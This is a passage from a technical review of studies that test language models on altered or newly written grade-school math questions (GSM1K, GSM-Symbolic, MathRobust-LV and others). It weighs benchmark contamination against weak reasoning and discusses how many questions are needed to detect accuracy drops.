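The 20 models in the re-run date from 2023 and 2024. Two later studies gave GSM-Symbolic variants to newer open-weight models and found average drops of 2.4 and 3.1 percentage points, compared with 5.3 in the re-run. But most of the newer models are more accurate, and these drops shrink as scores approach 100% even if the underlying effect stays the same. The most direct evidence on contamination, from a test that predates the Apple paper, suggests that memorizing GSM8K problems raised some models' scores, but probably not by enough to explain the largest GSM-Symbolic drop.

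### Newly written questions

One way to find out whether models have memorised a test is to write a similar one and keep it private. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their company, Scale AI, paid people about $180,000 to write and check the new test, GSM1K, without help from language models.

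The writers produced 2,108 problems, aiming to match GSM8K's mix of solution lengths. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded problems where the two answers differed. The team kept 1,205 of the 1,375 problems that passed every check, choosing those with answers about as large as GSM8K's. This last step removes much of the difference in number size that complicates the comparison in GSM-Symbolic.

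When people tried to pick out one GSM1K question from among four GSM8K questions, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, they solved an average of 4.4 questions from GSM1K or 4.1 from GSM8K, a difference that chance could easily explain with only 14 people. GSM1K is therefore probably no harder than GSM8K.

The worst models scored about 8 points lower on the new GSM1k questions than on GSM8K. Nearly every Phi and Mistral model did worse on the new questions, and Gemma, Yi and CodeLlama models showed a weaker version of the same pattern. The strongest models of the time, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, had little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues reported standard errors and significance tests. Their comparison can detect smaller drops than GSM-Symbolic can because it has over 1,200 questions on each side. For a model with 80%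 accuracy, the standard error of the drop is about 1.6 points, so the comparison can reliably detect a drop of about 4.5 points. With the paired test on GSM-Symbolic's 100 templates, the drop has to be 7 to 8.5 points.

To see whether memory was the cause, the team measured how probable each model found the text of the GSM8K test. For a text of *c* characters, made up of tokens *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the measure is

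(1 / *c*) × Σ log *p*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> | all earlier tokens).

A model that has trained on the questions should find them more probable. Models with higher values did tend to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03). That is a modest relationship, which accounts for about 13% of the variation in the models' ranks. (The paper's abstract prints 0.36 as the squared correlation, but the main text gives it as the correlation itself.)

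Some models don't fit the pattern. The Llemma models assigned the GSM8K text a high probability, and their developers had found a few GSM8K questions in the training data, yet their accuracy barely dropped. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops, although it assigned the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggested that a developer can fit a model too closely to GSM8K without training on the test questions, for example by collecting similar problems or by releasing whichever version of the model scores best on GSM8K.

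### How much of the GSM-Symbolic drop could be memory

If contamination has inflated a model's GSM8K score, its score should usually drop at least as much on GSM1K as on GSM-Symbolic. Memorizing GSM8K helps little on GSM1K, where the questions have new stories and steps, but it still gives some advantage on GSM-Symbolic, where each variant keeps the story and steps of a GSM8K question.

Phi-2 lost 6 points on GSM1K but 20.3 points on the variants in the re-run. By this reasoning, contamination explains less than a third of its drop. The GSM1K figure is uncertain by about 4 points either way and the re-run figure by more, and the two studies used different prompts. Memorization could also lower accuracy more on a variant than on a new question if the model repeats the original answer. Even so, something other than contamination probably causes much of Phi-2's drop, which fits the evidence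 from the code prompts that its arithmetic is weak.

GSM1K and GSM-Symbolic give similar results for the extreme cases but not for the model families in between. Phi-2 and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 had the largest drops in the re-run, and they come from the two families that did worst on GSM1K. GPT-4o had almost no drop on GSM-Symbolic. But without Phi-2, Microsoft's models dropped by an average of 3.9 points in the re-run, the same as Google's.

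GSM1K is also relevant to the claim that models can't reason. Phi-2 solved more than half of its questions, about as many as Llama2-70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters. Because the questions were new, Phi-2 can't have been reciting their solutions. It could still have been pattern-matching in the Apple team's broader sense, adapting steps from similar problems, but that matching would have to be flexible enough to work on problems that people wrote from scratch.

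The strongest models showed no drop, perhaps because their developers kept GSM8K out of the training data more carefully, or perhaps because the models are good enough at mathematics not to need memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues favoured the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, and it would be odd for a company to protect only its largest model from contamination.

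### GSM-Symbolic scores of newer models

Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025), in *MathRobust-LV*, gave GSM-Symbolic to 21 open-weight models, most of them from 2025, as preparation for a test of their own. Nineteen scored lower on the variants than on GSM8K, with an average drop of 2.4 points. The team also tested the longer questions. These are the percentages for nine of the models:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | GSM8K | Variants | One clause more | Two clauses more |
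|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.8 | 75.0 | 72.1 | 58.2 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.1 | 82.6 | 75.9 | 67.6 | 44.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 | 89.2 | 86.5 | 79.2 | 63.5 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 3.8 | 88.6 | 91.5 | 90.1 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.0 | 95.0 | 91.3 | 88.5 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.2 | 94.7 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 87.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 8.2 | 93.4 | 91.7 | 86.9 | 83.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.7 | 95.1 | 94.5 | 91.6 | 88.3 |
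| Qwen3-14B | 14.8 | 96.3 | 93.9 | 92.9 | 89.4 |

(The paper labels its GSM8K column "GSM1k", but the scores are for the GSM8K test set and have nothing to do with Zhang and colleagues' questions.)

Scores have changed most since 2024 on the longer questions. On questions with two added clauses, Phi-3.5-mini scored 44.8% in the Apple study, while Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a later Microsoft model of about the same size, scored 85.3%. Qwen3-8B scored 87.9%, almost the same as GPT-4o's 88.0% in 2024. The steep decline that Mirzadeh and colleagues observed was therefore not a fixed limit of small models.

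Their inference that more training would not improve reasoning also looks doubtful. Microsoft made Phi-4-mini-reasoning by further training a version of Phi-4-mini to write out long solutions. The two models have nearly the same GSM8K score, but the reasoning version scores 22 points higher on the hardest questions. Apple's variants have been public since 2024, so some of this gain may come from contamination with GSM-Symbolic itself.

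Kirtane and colleagues reported no uncertainty, and they compared the variants with the full GSM8K test, which doesn't hold the templates fixed. Some of the scores also seem to reflect something other than mathematics. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, an Nvidia model built on Llama, scored between 78.7% and 80.0% on all four sets of questions. If difficulty caused its mistakes, the model would have done worse on the longer questions. More likely, about a fifth of its responses failed for an unrelated reason, such as an unfinished solution or an answer the grading program could not read.

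### Fresh variants in fifteen languages

Enevoldsen and colleagues generated their own variants, so models could not have memorised them from Apple's release. They tested 36 instruction-tuned models, most released since 2025, including Qwen3, Qwen3.5, Google's Gemma 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3. The prompt contained no worked examples. The average drop of 3.1 points is close to the one Kirtane and colleagues found, which is some evidence that exposure to Apple's variants in training is not the main reason newer models do better.

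In the team's scores, averaged over all 15 languages, the newer Qwen3 models dropped less than Qwen2.5 models of similar size. Qwen2.5-3B dropped by 4.9 points and Qwen3-4B by 1.9. Qwen2.5-7B dropped by 4.0 points and Qwen3-8B by 2.4. These Qwen3 figures are with extended reasoning turned off. For the 11 models in the main analysis that were tested both ways, turning it on reduced the average drop from 3.0 points to 2.4.

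The drop was smallest in English, at 1.7 points, and largest in Russian, at 5.5 points (95% interval 4.6 to 6.5). Contamination should produce the largest drop in English, because GSM8K is an English test and models have had the most opportunity to memorise the English questions, although translations of some are also public.

Most of that difference is probably due to the models' higher accuracy in English, which leaves less room for a drop in points. In odds, the drop was nearly the same in every language, with an average effect of −0.30 on the log-odds scale and a standard deviation between languages of only 0.06. That still counts against contamination as the main cause, because if it were, the effect in English should stand out in odds too. The evidence would be stronger if the English interval were narrower.

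### Other ways of changing the questions

Kirtane and colleagues designed MathRobust-LV to change the wording of problems but not the mathematics. They took 65 difficult problems from MATH and 65 from other school competitions, and had Claude and Gemini rewrite each one four times. The rewritten problems have new stories, names and letters for the unknowns, but the numbers and the answer stay the same. For example, a problem about two people who walk dogs for pay became one about two book collectors.

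Of the 29 open-weight models, 24 did worse on the 520 rewritten problems, and the average drop was 2.6 points. The rewritten problems kept the same numbers, so larger numbers can't explain the drop, but chance could. With 130 original problems, the standard error of a score of 80% is 3.5 points, and the paper gives no uncertainty for any model. By the coin-toss calculation, only two drops reach two standard errors, those of OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B (11.5 points) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (9.6 points). The average is also less certain than it might seem from the count of 24 out of 29, because all the models were tested on the same 130 originals and any chance effects from that set are shared.

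The full results allow a rough check for memorisation. If models had memorised MATH, a widely used public test, rewording should lower their scores more on its problems than on the other competition problems. The average drop was smaller on the MATH problems (1.5 points) than on the others (3.6 points). This difference may be due to chance, since there were only 65 originals of each kind, and the other competition problems were also public. Still, there is no sign here that memorisation of MATH caused the drop.

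In *GSM-Identity*, Negi, Puccetti and Esuli (2026) kept the GSM8K questions but replaced their numbers with equivalent expressions that are harder to recognise, much as one might write 2³ for 8. They tested models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Models specialised for mathematics kept most of their accuracy, while general-purpose models lost a significant amount. The team sees this as a way to separate reasoning from memorisation. However, the changed questions require extra mathematics, so a general-purpose model that never relied on memory may still fail because it is worse at working out the expressions.

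The more valuable part of the study is its comparison with people. On the altered questions, models with around seven billion parameters did about as well as people, while those with more than 70 billion were more accurate than people and less affected by the changes. Mirzadeh and colleagues assumed that someone who understands a problem would almost never fail an altered version of it. They meant versions with new names, which are easier than the alterations in this study, so the human results don't refute their assumption. But the results show why a drop in model accuracy should be compared with human performance before it counts as evidence that a model lacks understanding.

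Other studies report much larger numbers that measure something different. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh changed names or the way numbers are written in 677 GSM8K problems. Between 28.8% and 45.1% of answers flipped in Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A flip can go in either direction, so if 15% of answers change from right to wrong and 15% from wrong to right, the flip rate is 30% and accuracy stays the same. The result supports the Apple paper's claim that models are inconsistent, but it can't show that they do worse on altered questions.

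*Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* covers more recent models: a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B. When the researchers replaced the numbers in GSM8K questions, accuracy fell by 12 to 26 points. These drops are conditional, meaning they are measured only on questions the model had already solved. This measure shows a drop even when a model's true accuracy hasn't changed. A model with a 90% chance of solving any question, original or altered, would start at 100% on the questions it had solved and fall to 90% on their altered versions. In a model that accurate, the measure alone can't explain a 26-point drop, but it may explain most of a 12-point one. The same models were far more stable on MAWPS and MultiArith, two older sets of school word problems.

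### Comparing the drops

The table compares the studies that measured an ordinary difference in accuracy. It leaves out GSM-Identity because its changes made the questions harder on purpose.

| Study | Change to the questions | Open-weight models | Drop (points) | Uncertainty reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Długosz and colleagues | New names and numbers | 20, from 2023 and 2024 | 5.3 on average | For each model |
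| Zhang and colleagues | Newly written questions | Phi, Mistral, Llama, Gemma and others, up to 2024 | From none to about 8 | For each model |
| Kirtane and colleagues, GSM-Symbolic | New names and numbers | 21, mostly from 2025 | 2.4 on average | No |
| Enevoldsen and colleagues | New names and numbers, 15 languages | 36, mostly from 2025 and 2026 | 3.1 on average, 1.7 in English | For each language |
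| Kirtane and colleagues, MathRobust-LV | New wording, same numbers | 29, mostly from 2025 | 2.6 on average | No |

Across the studies, most open-weight models do somewhat worse on altered questions, and drops of more than 10 points are rare. Three of the five rows use the same 100 GSM8K questions, which makes this agreement weaker evidence. If those questions happen to have easy numbers, the drops in all three rows are too large. GSM1K, MathRobust-LV and GSM-Ranges don't have this problem. In GSM-Ranges, new numbers of the same length raised errors by an average of 1.5 points.

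### Scores near 100%

In Enevoldsen and colleagues' results, models with mid-range accuracy had the largest drops. Models that scored above 90% on the variants lost an average of 1.7 points, those between 40% and 75% lost 5.1, and those below 25% lost 2.0. The weakest models have few correct answers to lose, while the strongest solve almost every question and are likely to lose few. Enevoldsen and colleagues found no correlation between a model's accuracy and its drop (r = −0.02), but this doesn't show that better models are just as fragile, because a correlation only measures a straight-line trend.

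A constant odds ratio produces the same pattern. The next table applies the study's odds ratio of 0.74 to models of different accuracy, assuming all questions are equally hard. The last column gives the number of original questions needed to detect the drop 80% of the time, using the same coin-toss calculation as before and assuming plenty of variants.

| Accuracy on originals (%) | Accuracy on variants (%) | Drop (points) | Original questions needed |
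|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42.5 | 7.5 | about 350 |
| 80 | 74.7 | 5.3 | about 450 |
| 95 | 93.4 | 1.6 | about 1,400 |
| 99 | 98.7 | 0.3 | about 6,500 |

As models become more accurate, their scores vary less by chance, but the drop shrinks even faster, so detecting it takes more questions. Comparing questions from the same template would roughly halve the number needed. Even then, 100 originals would be far too few for a model with 95% accuracy, and the whole GSM8K test would not be enough for one with 99%.

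We would expect higher accuracy alone to produce part of the fall since 2024 from 5.3 points to 2 or 3. The odds ratios suggest a real but smaller improvement, from a median of 0.57 for the older models to 0.74 for the newer ones, although the two studies used different prompts and regressions.

Cobbe and colleagues estimated that up to 2% of GSM8K's problems contain serious errors, so faulty questions may also account for many of the mistakes of a model that scores 98%. Enevoldsen and colleagues found one such question while correcting the templates. It asks how much more likely one result of rolling dice is than another, and both "25 percentage points" and "twice as likely" are reasonable answers. They reworded it, and Qwen3.5-27B then scored 98.0% on their English variants.

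Sturgeon, in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), called the test saturated for the strongest models and concluded that the 2024 observations no longer describe them. This doesn't settle how small open-weight models behave, and grade-school questions can still be used to measure a drop in their scores. Qwen3-0.6B scored 77.3% on the English variants with extended reasoning and 57.0% without it, and Gemma 3 1B scored 55.6%.
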